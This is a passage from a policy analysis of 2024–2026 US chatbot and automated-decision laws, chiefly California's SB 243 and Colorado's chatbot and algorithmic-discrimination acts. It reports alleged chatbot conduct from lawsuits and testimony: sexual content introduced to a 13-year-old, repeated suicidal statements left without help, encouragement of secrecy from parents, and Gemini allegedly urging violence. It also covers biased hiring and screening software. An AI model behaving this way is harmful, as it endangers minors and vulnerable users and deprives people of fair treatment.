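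Durbin and Hawley's arbitration bill of November 2026 is the closest Congress has come to answering Doe, who had asked for open courts 14 months earlier. Other complaints prompted the bill. At a hearing the next day, survivors testified about sexual exploitation on the gaming platform Roblox, and Hawley said the company used arbitration clauses to keep victims out of court. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration did not reflect its safety record. Mollenkamp reported that the law professor Myriam Gilles told senators a right to sue is "a right in name only" if it ends in secret arbitration. Doe's case is an example, since the company she sued invoked its contract after she had filed.

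Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, which gave supporters one more chance in the last weeks of 2026. But the liability measure in the senators' amendment concerns child sexual abuse, so it would do little for a family like the Raines, whose case against OpenAI is about suicide.

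## State chatbot laws in California and Colorado, 2025–2026

While Congress debated the GUARD Act, states passed their own chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had them by September 2026. Megan Garcia, whose son had used Character.AI, testified for California's law and welcomed it when the governor signed it. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter had used the same app, asked Colorado lawmakers for a law but then opposed the one they wrote.

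### California's SB 243 and AB 1064

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued Character.AI. Garcia testified for the bill in Sacramento before she spoke to the US Senate that September. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reports that Padilla said the issue hit close to home after the death of Adam Raine. Raine died in April 2025, so his case can't have inspired the bill, but it may have helped it pass.

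The bill that reached the governor required chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a person, every three hours if the user is a minor. It also banned sexually explicit images for minors and required companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that the bill had narrowed considerably since its first draft and had lost supporters as a result. Legislators had dropped a requirement for outside audits and a ban on unpredictable rewards, which can keep people using an app the way a slot machine keeps them playing. They had also exempted some video game characters and smart speakers.

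Common Sense Media, whose Robbie Torney later testified beside Garcia in Washington, was among the groups that withdrew their support. It objected to exemptions that it thought favored the industry. Garcia continued to support the bill, with good reason, because it contained the crisis referral that she said her son never got. It also still included a private right of action, which lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

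Common Sense Media preferred Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations, among other harms. The bill came closer to the ban for minors that Garcia later asked Congress for. The legislature passed both bills. On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban for minors.

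Receiving both bills may have made it easier for Newsom to veto the stricter one, AB 1064, because he could still tell parents he had signed a chatbot law. However, his stated objection was that AB 1064 was too broad, and he might have vetoed it anyway. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026. On September 1, 2026, Tobey and colleagues still listed SB 243 as California's companion chatbot law.

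### Montoya and the Colorado bill

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after she opened a Character.AI account. Police who examined her phone found that the app's chatbots had introduced sexual content she hadn't asked for, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Her mother, Montoya, says Juliana then told another chatbot more than 52 times that she wanted to take her life, and that it never offered help or alerted anyone. The family's lawsuit made similar allegations, and Character.AI settled it in January 2026, along with Garcia's and several others.

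NPR reports that Montoya contacted Colorado lawmakers because she hoped to help design a law. Representative Sean Camacho, a Denver Democrat, introduced HB26-1263 on February 19, 2026. He told The Colorado Sun (2026) that constituents had raised the subject with him more than any other except the state's limit on taxes, and that some of them said chatbots had "sexually groomed" their children. Complaints from families like Montoya's therefore seem to have done much to put the issue on the legislature's agenda.

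They had much less influence on the first draft. Camacho said the sponsors had worked with technology companies on rules the companies could reasonably follow, and had borrowed parts of other states' laws. Nobody had yet registered to lobby against the bill. One opponent, writing as slowtechrevolution, says in *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* that the lawmakers never brought parents like Montoya into the discussions.

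The first hearing was on March 26, before the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee. Montoya testified against the bill, saying "No bill is better than this bill," according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. She argued that it would lead parents to believe their children were safe when they weren't. Mandi Furniss, who attended the US Senate committee's vote on the GUARD Act a month later, also testified against the Colorado bill. The House committee approved it 10 to 3.

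The parents featured prominently in the news, but the speakers were a much more varied group. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists nine people for the bill, six against, six who wanted amendments and one neutral. The supporters included the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault, whose witness cited a test of Character.AI by two advocacy groups. Testers posing as minors had roughly 600 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every five minutes. The test involved no real children, so it has the same weakness as Torney's research.

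### The Senate hearing of May 5

The Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee heard the bill on May 5, a day after it reached the Senate and eight days before the legislature had to adjourn. The Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing lists 21 speakers.

| Position | Speakers | Whom they represented |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 10 | Blue Rising (2), Mothers Against Media Addiction (2), Parents Rise, National Parents Union, McBride Impact, Social Media Victims Law Center, themselves (2, including Montoya) |
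| Wanted amendments | 2 | Children's Hospital Colorado, the Kempe Foundation |
| For | 8 | Healthier Colorado, Colorado Alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, Colorado PTA, Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault, themselves (3) |
| None recorded | 1 | Mary Rosess, no affiliation listed |

The committee approved the bill 5 to 0, although more speakers opposed it than supported it. The number of speakers is a poor measure of a bill, since ten people from allied groups may represent fewer families than one PTA witness. But the opponents included the bereaved mother whose case was best known in the state and a lawyer from a firm that represents families suing technology companies. The firm has an interest in strong grounds for lawsuits, but it also knows from experience which rules companies can avoid.

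No AI company or technology trade group appears on this list or the one from the March hearing. The opponent who writes as slowtechrevolution remembers a senator asking a "tech lobbyist" who would decide what was feasible, and the lobbyist answering that companies would set an industry standard. No such person appears in the official record, which may have left out someone called on to answer a question, or the writer may have mistaken another witness for a lobbyist. The companies had already talked to the sponsors about the bill, so they had little need to testify.

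The testimony at this hearing can't have produced the wording of the sponsors' two amendments, though the March testimony may have. The sponsors handed out the amendments at 4:52 p.m., eleven minutes before the first witness spoke. The committee adopted both shortly after 6:10 p.m. and approved the bill at 6:21. According to slowtechrevolution, one senator choked up as she told Montoya that this was the best the committee could do.

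A press release from the sponsors' side, Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee*, described the deaths of a 16-year-old and a 14-year-old in terms that match Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, but did not mention Juliana. The sponsors could cite bereaved families in other states in support of the bill, while the Colorado mother at the hearing opposed it.

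### Changes to the text

Parents won some improvements to the bill after March 26, even though they kept asking lawmakers to reject it. The table shows the bill's progress from its introduction to the Senate committee's vote.

| | Introduced, February 19 | After the House floor debate, April 20 | After the Senate committee, May 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content for minors | "Reasonable measures" to prevent it | "Technically feasible measures" | "Technically feasible measures" |
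| Finding out users' ages | No duty | Companies must estimate ages | Companies must estimate ages, and the estimate counts as knowledge |
| Kinds of product exempted | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots built into other apps | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt, except companions and social media features |
| Penalty | $1,000 per violation | $5,000 for each violating output | $5,000 for each violating output |
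| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The requirement to estimate ages was probably the most important gain. As introduced, the bill protected minors only if the company knew, or was reasonably certain, that they were minors, so a company could avoid most of its duties by not asking users their age. At the March hearing, the House committee also replaced "minor users" with "minor account holders", which opponents said would exclude a child using an adult's account. The House version that the Colorado General Assembly printed after the April debate covers both minor users and minor account holders.

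One change closely matches the testimony of Montoya, who wanted no bill at all. She told the House committee that a chatbot had ignored more than 52 statements that Juliana wanted to die. At the time, the bill required only "reasonable efforts" to refer such a user to a crisis service. In April the House made the referral compulsory, and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* by Camacho added "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators". Others may have suggested the phrase, and the official summary of the final act mentions only a response protocol, but this match is the best evidence that her account affected the wording.

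The House exempted many health care providers after the Colorado Hospital Association asked for amendments in March. It also exempted shopping and customer service tools, including ones that handle payments, after the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments. The Boys & Girls Clubs' witness wanted amendments in March and supported the bill in May. The committee also exempted theme park and video game characters that talk only about the park or the game, though nobody at the March hearing appeared for a theme park or a video game company. Those exemptions look harmless, but they show that someone could get a clause into the bill without testifying in public.

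The exemption for chatbots built into other apps matters far more because it could cover Google's and Meta's products. The original version might have exempted a chatbot in a photo-sharing app even if the chatbot was as talkative as Character.AI. The House removed the exemption, and the Senate committee brought back a narrower one. A chatbot inside an email program could be exempt, but one designed to simulate companionship, or one inside a social media app, could not. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* also words the exemption circularly. It says that a built-in feature isn't a conversational AI service if, among other conditions, it isn't a conversational AI service, which leaves the exemption's scope open to dispute.

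The same amendment widened the exemption for voice and text assistants on consumer devices. Under the House version, an assistant lost its exemption if it could "maintain" dialogue about suicide. The committee changed this to "encourage". An assistant that kept talking with a suicidal child without urging the child to do anything might therefore escape the law, even though Montoya's complaint about the second chatbot was that it did nothing.

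The House also rejected several amendments that resembled the parents' accounts. Republican Brandi Bradley wanted to ban "grooming behavior", which she defined as building a minor's trust to increase dependence, for instance by encouraging secrecy. Her colleague Chris Richardson proposed barring chatbots from encouraging minors to keep information from a parent or other trusted adult. Matthew Raine had described such encouragement to the US Senate. An attempt to revive Richardson's amendment lost 23 to 40. His amendment to stop companies from using minors' conversations for advertising also failed.

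There were reasonable objections to the wording of the first two. Bradley's definition included "mirroring emotional language", which a chatbot does whenever it tells a sad child that it's sorry. Under Richardson's, a chatbot that advised a girl to tell a teacher about her violent father instead of confronting him might have broken the law. Lawmakers could have fixed both with narrower wording. Richardson had voted against the bill in committee, so the sponsors had less reason to bargain with him.

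### The "technically feasible" standard

In March the parents objected mainly to the phrase "reasonable measures". Antonia Merzon of Blue Rising, a Colorado nonprofit, said it would let companies decide what was reasonable. Camacho replied that it was a well-known legal standard, like the one that requires landlords to keep homes habitable. In April he nevertheless replaced the phrase in the section on sexual content with "technically feasible", which the parents disliked just as much.

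The new phrase, "technically feasible measures," is probably stricter than "reasonable measures." Healthier Colorado's *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor's Desk* (2026) argues that the only question is whether a system can do something, regardless of cost. Suppose one filter stops 90 percent of sexual messages to minors, and a second stops 99 percent but doubles the cost of running the chatbot. A company could argue that the first filter is a reasonable measure, but on Healthier Colorado's reading, the new phrase would require the second.

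But the House version doesn't define the phrase, so that reading isn't certain. Montoya said it would give companies too much power to decide whether they had to act. The attorney general and the courts would formally decide, since they enforce the law, but a company knows far more than either about what its model can do, and may be the only source of evidence that a better filter exists.

The deeper disagreement is about what should happen if even the best filter fails too often. Under either phrase, a company that has done everything feasible can keep offering its chatbot to children even if 1 percent of sexual messages still get through. Montoya thinks it should have to withdraw the product. "They need to keep them off the shelves – it's that simple," she said in a statement quoted in the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026). Weeks after her family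 sued, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18. This gives her argument some support, because a law could have required what the company was able to do voluntarily.

On May 8 the Senate rejected an amendment meant to address Montoya's objection. It was the only Senate floor amendment to fail, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The approaching deadline can't fully explain the rejection, because the Senate adopted four other amendments that day and the House accepted them four days later. One of the four came from Kyle Mullica, a Democrat who represents Montoya's district and also voted for the failed amendment.

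Mullica cited Juliana's death when he proposed that chatbots shut down any conversation that turned sexual. The Herald reported that the rule would apply even when the chatbot raised the subject. The official summary of the final act is narrower, describing a protocol to stop "in response to a user prompt regarding sexual conduct with a minor." If that is all the law requires, the protocol would not have applied at the start of Juliana's sexual conversations, which police found the chatbots had initiated. The requirement for technically feasible measures would still apply in such cases.

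Montoya still opposed the bill, saying the amendment would write loopholes into law. Mullica told reporters he was sorry she felt that way but did not want to "sit idly by". The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11 on May 11, with members of both parties on each side, and the House gave final approval the next day, 42 to 22. Montoya asked Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, to veto it, but he signed it on May 29 (Murray, 2026, *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*, Denver Post).

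### Rules and enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the legislature gave the office no extra money to do it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the nonpartisan estimate of the act's cost, assumes that the office can collect and publish the companies' annual reports within its existing budget, but doesn't mention investigations. A private right of action, which California's law includes, would have let families sue over violations that the state had no time to pursue.

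Even the act's supporters have published different figures for the penalty. In mid-May, Healthier Colorado put it at $1,000 per violation. Two weeks later, the group's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) put it at $20,000, the usual maximum under the state's consumer protection law. Denver's Channel 7 had reported $5,000. How violations are counted may matter more than the amount. If each output counts separately, as the House decided in April, 100 sexual messages to one child would cost a company $500,000 at the $5,000 rate.

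The duties begin on January 1, 2027. The act doesn't require detailed rules, but Attorney General Phil Weiser decided to write some, partly to settle what companies must put in their annual reports. According to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, it published a draft on August 11, alongside rules for the state's separate law on automated decisions, and took comments until October 26.

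Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies get at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw correctly noted that this promise wouldn't bind the office later, and asked for a chance to correct problems before any penalty. He also wanted the rules to separate systemic failures from "isolated errors", and a large company could treat what Juliana's family described as an isolated error.

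On the consumer side, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay filed comments asking for stronger rules, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on October 26. Crenshaw acknowledged that the office had already made some changes in response to business comments in September. Rulemaking gives companies another chance to shape a law after legislators pass it, and few parents have the time or legal help to follow the process.

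### Who drafts the state bills

In Denver7's *Colorado parents and advocates say the AI chatbot bill doesn't do enough*, Dawn Reinfeld of Blue Rising said Colorado had let some of the biggest technology companies write a bill to regulate themselves, while Healthier Colorado denied that the industry wrote it. Camacho said the sponsors had consulted companies but had also borrowed from other states.

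Bills elsewhere make Reinfeld's suspicion more plausible. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six had much the same structure as Oregon's, but differed from it in similar ways:

- **Built-in chatbots:** five of the six, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots housed inside another service.
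- **Lawsuits:** the bills limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- **Age:** careful wording decided when a company had to treat someone as a minor. In Arizona the extra duties covered only account holders, so a child using a chatbot without an account would get no benefit from them.

Transformer inferred that someone had coordinated the bills. States often copy one another, so similar text alone is weak evidence. But Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer reported no such role in Colorado, though it said industry there was vocal in support. By September, all six states except Arizona had passed chatbot laws.

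NPR's investigation, published on September 18, found that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many of the state bills, and that some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Several bills, including those in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, largely followed California's SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. Garcia's testimony helped pass a law that other states used as a model, but some left out the right to sue that had made the law valuable to families like hers.

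Google has a direct interest in these laws. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged him to commit violence. Google replied that AI models aren't perfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. A state law that exempts built-in features might not cover some uses of Gemini, such as help inside an email program.

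Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the carve-outs or its part in drafting them. Koustubh Bagchi, vice president of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer he had seen no model bill, but that Google was consistent about what it wanted when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. He also defended narrow wording on age, raising the same privacy objection that critics made to the GUARD Act's age checks. That objection applies to Colorado's final law, which requires age estimates, but it isn't a reason to exempt a chatbot inside another app.

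Outside groups, including critics of the industry, often draft bills. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill endorsed by more than 70 organizations, treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for injuries. Legislators with small staffs need such drafts. A better test of capture than outside drafting is whether legislators know who wrote a clause and hear from someone it would hurt. In Colorado, the parents were able to object in public to the exemptions and to the wording on feasibility, and the sponsors accepted some of their points.

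### A limited law or none

The sponsors argued that Colorado should not wait another year. Camacho told the House committee that chatbots operated "under no legal duty to consider the well-being of the user" and called the bill a first step. His cosponsor Javier Mabrey suggested that Polis, a wealthy technology investor, might veto anything stronger, and hoped that the next governor would be more willing to regulate. Healthier Colorado cited social media, saying that a decade had passed before anyone dealt with the harm.

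Camacho overstated the gap in the law. The Montoyas had sued Character.AI under existing law and reached a settlement, and Kentucky's attorney general had also sued the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. But lawsuits come after someone is hurt, while a duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service applies before then. If Character.AI had been under that duty in 2023 and obeyed it, Juliana would have received the referral that her mother says she never got.

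Mabrey's fear of a veto was reasonable, given that Newsom had vetoed AB 1064. But Polis signed the bill even after the Senate added Mullica's tougher rule on sexual conversations and the House raised the penalties. The sponsors may have been able to get a stronger bill signed than they thought, though nobody can know whether Polis would also have accepted a ban for minors or a right to sue.

Parents had three main arguments for passing nothing. One, from Montoya, was that the law would give families false confidence. This is possible, but few parents study state chatbot laws, and those worried enough to do so will probably also hear the criticism.

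Another argument against the bill was that it would protect companies in court. One opponent, writing as slowtechrevolution, expected judges to throw out families' existing lawsuits because of bills like this one. Nothing in the House version would have that effect. But the argument has some merit for future cases, because a company could tell a jury that it had followed the state's rules, and that might persuade some jurors.

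The strongest argument was that passing a weak law keeps legislators from returning to the subject. In slowtechrevolution's experience, they promise to strengthen a bill next session and then say they can't revisit the issue for years. Colorado is a partial counterexample, because its legislature rewrote its 2024 law on automated decisions before the law took effect. However, businesses had pressed for that revision, and parents can't assume that lawmakers will reopen a law as quickly to make it tougher.

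On October 13, 2026, parents working with Blue Rising asked for a stronger chatbot law in the 2027 session. Weiser, then the Democratic candidate for governor, stood with them, according to Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*. The campaign had continued after the limited law passed, and the law's sponsors had said publicly that they would come back to it. On balance, the sponsors were right to pass the bill, because it created duties that Colorado companies didn't have before and took away no one's right to sue. But their case depended on a promise to improve the law, and whether they meant it won't be clear until the 2027 session.

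## People affected by automated decisions about jobs, housing and services, 2024–2026

On May 5, 2026, the Colorado Senate committee that heard Juliana Peralta's mother also took up SB26-189, a bill on software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. Ten speakers opposed the chatbot bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), nobody opposed SB26-189, although it scrapped much of a stronger law that the state had passed in 2024 and never put into force.

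The 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, addressed algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system disadvantages people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait. Such discrimination may affect far more people than any harm witnesses have described to Congress, but hardly any of those affected have appeared before a committee.

### Why a rejected applicant seldom testifies

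People often don't know that a company used an algorithm to reject them, as the ACLU of Colorado pointed out when lawmakers announced a bill on the subject in August 2025. They also have little reason to ask about a job rejection, since most people who apply for a job don't get it, whereas they would question a false debt or a wrongful arrest.

Applicants who do find out still can't show that the software harmed them, because discrimination shows up only when someone compares many applicants. Suppose the bus driver, evicted after his bank froze his account, applies to a large landlord whose software scores 1,000 people. He is one of 200 immigrants among them. The immigrants as a group would be as reliable tenants as the others, but the software gives lower scores to people with short credit histories, which immigrants are more likely to have.

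| | Immigrants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Approved | 80 (40%) | 400 (50%) |
| Rejected | 120 | 400 |

If immigrants had been approved at the same rate as everyone else, 100 would have got through, so 20 of them were denied a home because of the software. The driver knows only that he is one of the 120 it rejected. There is a one in six chance that he is one of the 20, and only the landlord and the software company have the results that would reveal the pattern. If he testified, the landlord could truthfully answer that it had turned down 400 other people too. But he could name the day his bank froze his account and show what he lost.

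A few people have learned that software helped reject them, and most of them went to court. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, found out when an apartment management company wrote that a third-party screening service had turned her down. The service, SafeRent, settled her class action in 2024 for more than $2 million without admitting wrongdoing. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which makes hiring software, alleging that it helped more than 100 employers reject him. Lawsuits fit this kind of injury better than hearings do because plaintiffs, unlike witnesses, can demand the company's records.

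### What Colorado required in 2024

The sponsor of SB 24-205, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut legislators on shared wording so that states wouldn't each invent their own rules, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. The bill did not originate in a victim's story.

Colorado's law covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about things like work, housing and health care. Developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the steps that would count as evidence of that care. A deployer had to assess a system's impact, review it every year for discrimination, and tell people when it was a substantial factor in a decision about them. It also had to let them correct wrong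 data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible. Both developers and deployers had to report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it to the attorney general, who had sole power to enforce the law.

The annual review would have helped the bus driver most, because it would have required his landlord to look for the gap between 40 and 50 percent even if no rejected tenant suspected it.

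At the first hearing, on April 24, 2024, most of the businesses and technology groups that spoke thought the bill premature. According to *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Modugno, 2024), the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than 1,000 businesses, opposed it. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told senators that as a Black American he knew discrimination well, but that it was not always possible to pinpoint what had caused an AI system's unfair result or who was responsible. For that reason, he argued, they should strengthen civil rights laws instead. A rejected applicant would face the same problem in proving a case under those laws.

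The Senate committee approved the bill by 3 votes to 2. It reached the House on May 3, and a House committee heard it the next evening. One of the 17 witnesses supported it as written, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). The two labor representatives and the Denver chamber of commerce opposed it. The committee passed it 7 to 4, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, five weeks after its introduction. Since the bill passed despite the testimony, Rodriguez's position as majority leader probably mattered more than anything the witnesses said.

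### The failed revision and the delay

Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser had promised in an open letter to revise the law before its duties began on February 1, 2026. Rodriguez's first attempt, SB 25-318, was heard on May 5, 2025. Eight of the nine witnesses came from business groups and one from the state AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). None supported the bill. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called it inadequate and asked for a year's delay. He suggested that deployers might begin by only disclosing that they used AI, leaving the costly impact assessments to developers. Rodriguez moved to shelve his own bill, and the committee voted 5 to 2 in favor of his motion.

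That August Polis called a special session on the state budget and added AI to its agenda. According to the Colorado AFL-CIO (2025), he wanted to repeal or greatly weaken the law. The federation joined about 50 other organizations in supporting a simpler replacement called the AI Sunshine Act, which Rodriguez sponsored as SB 25B-004. The bill would have kept people's rights to know about an automated decision and to correct the data behind it, and would have made developers share responsibility when a system broke existing law.

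The hearing on August 21 was by far the friendliest to people affected by these systems. Of 45 witnesses, 26 supported the bill, including all eight who represented themselves, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). The committee passed it by a single vote. Within five days the legislature had replaced the whole plan, and the enacted version only postponed the 2024 law to June 30, 2026, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Comparing a bill's text before and after a hearing seldom shows the outcome so clearly. The testimony may have helped prevent a repeal, but none of the replacement the witnesses supported became law that summer.

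The delay also worked against people like the bus driver. Because the duties never began, no tenant ever received a notice or won an appeal under the 2024 law, so nobody could tell a committee what losing it would mean. Businesses had an easier loss to describe, because they could name an employer that had left and say when. According to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026), the software company Palantir had moved out of state because of the law. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce runs that news site, though, and companies usually move for more than one reason.

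### What the 2026 law kept and dropped

Polis convened a second working group in the summer of 2025, and it met largely in private. Unions, consumer groups and business associations approved the draft it published in March 2026, which is nearly identical to SB 26-189. The bill appeared on Friday evening, May 1. It had its first hearing the following Tuesday, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and received Polis's signature on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its requirements take effect on January 1, 2027.

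| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and yearly reviews | Yes | Dropped |
| Public statements about systems in use | Yes | Dropped |
| Documentation from developers to deployers | Yes | Kept |
| Notice that a system is involved | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation after a decision against someone | Yes | Kept, due within 30 days |
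| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that find and correct their own | 60 days' notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |
| Right to sue under the law | No | No |

The new law keeps most of the requirements that would tell the bus driver software had a part in his rejection, but drops those that could have revealed that the software was unfair. He will get a plain-language account of the system's role and can ask a person to reconsider. But a careful reviewer might look at his short credit history, find it accurate, and reject him again. He could still sue for discrimination under older laws, and if he wins, the 2026 law divides the blame between the developer and the deployer.

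Rodriguez was unhappy with the result. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) quotes him telling the committee that the money spent on the subject could have built a new wing of the Capitol. As a sponsor explaining a retreat, he had reason to blame lobbyists, and he was also under other pressure. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the 2024 law, and Weiser had agreed in April not to enforce it for the time being. Rodriguez did win one change to the draft, which cut the period for fixing violations from 90 days to 60 and made it expire in 2030.

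Of the earlier requests, Weiser's May 2025 suggestion most closely resembles the final law's rules for deployers, who now have to disclose but no longer have to assess. The AI Sunshine coalition can fairly claim some credit too, because its bill had included the rights to notice and correction. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked the committee for a private right of action because he expected more violations than the attorney general's office could handle. The Sum & Substance reported that business leaders had fought hard to keep one out.

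### Who testified at each stage

No complete witness list is available for the April 2024 hearing. The official records of the four later committee hearings on these bills list 94 witnesses.

| Whom the witness represented | May 2024 | May 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Advocacy and research groups | 1 | 0 | 17 | 9 |
| Unions | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
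| Businesses, schools and health providers | 10 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Government, including the working group's facilitator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 45 | 23 |

Twelve of the 94 (13 percent) represented themselves, against under 3 percent in Ban and colleagues' count of congressional witnesses. Colorado lets anyone sign up to testify, which presumably explains much of the difference. But people who represent themselves have not necessarily suffered the harm. Brown accounts for two of the twelve. Another, Kara Williams, is presumably the lawyer of that name who later commented on the chatbot rules for the privacy group EPIC.

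The count could also be too low. Michael Neil testified twice for the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and Lisbet Finseth once for the National Multiple Sclerosis Society, and either may have described something that happened to them. The official summaries give each speaker's name, affiliation and position, but not what they said. They also seem to miss some participants. The Sum & Substance reported requests in May 2026 from the AFL-CIO and the trade group TechNet. Neither is on the list of speakers, though they may have sent their requests in writing.

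How quickly the hearings were held explains part of the absence. In 2024 the House committee met on a Saturday evening, a day after the bill arrived, and in 2026 the Senate hearing came four days after introduction. A lobbyist can attend on such short notice, but a nurse's aide whom a hiring program had rejected in February would probably have missed the hearing.

### Patients and workers

Patients are better placed to testify than job applicants, because an insurer has to tell them when it won't pay, and their doctor can often say what care they needed. In May 2023 Gloria Bent told the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations about her late husband's fight with his private Medicare plan over coverage for rehabilitation. The subcommittee's later staff report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), used insurers' internal records and found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after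 a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. Bent couldn't have known that figure, and senators could have learned little from it about what a refusal does to a family. The report's recommendations went mainly to the agency that runs Medicare, so her testimony can't be matched to a clause in a law.

States have passed laws on insurance denials with much less help from patients. The California Medical Association sponsored California's SB 1120 of 2024, which requires a qualified clinician to make the final decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Two witnesses, both from organizations, testified at the Senate hearing on Colorado's HB 26-1139, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1139* (2026). The committee passed the bill unanimously. From January 2027,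 insurers that use AI to review claims for care must make sure that the system meets set requirements, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026). Doctors have their own reasons to dislike insurers' software, but their interests on this subject are close to their patients'.

Workers have relied on unions. California's SB 7, which unions supported, would have required human oversight before an employer used an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In Colorado, Rodriguez said that he had written SB 26-189 as a consumer protection measure and had not focused on employment. The law covers hiring and pay decisions but has no specific rules on automated supervision. Jade Kelly, president of a communications workers' local, told senators that the 60-day period for fixing violations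 took away one of workers' main protections. Kelly gave a union officer's valuable judgment of the clause, but a worker whom software had scheduled or dismissed could have told the committee what happened in the 60 days.

### Recorded harms and harmed witnesses

A public collection of AI incidents can show which harms the victims never testified about to a committee. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors check them. Several entries are about people who testified.

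| Incident in the database | Harmed party who testified |
|---|---|
| A wrongful arrest in Detroit | Robert Williams |
| Australia's robodebt scheme | Michael and others |
| Fake nude images at a New Jersey school | Francesca Mani and her mother |
| A Florida boy's suicide after using Character.AI | Megan Garcia |
| Amazon's experimental hiring software | None |

Amazon abandoned a piece of hiring software after its engineers found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Reuters reported this in 2018, citing people familiar with the project. Amazon replied that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so it isn't certain that anyone was denied a job because of it. Anyone who was had no way of finding out, so a committee that sought testimony only from victims, and not from insiders, would have found no witnesses.

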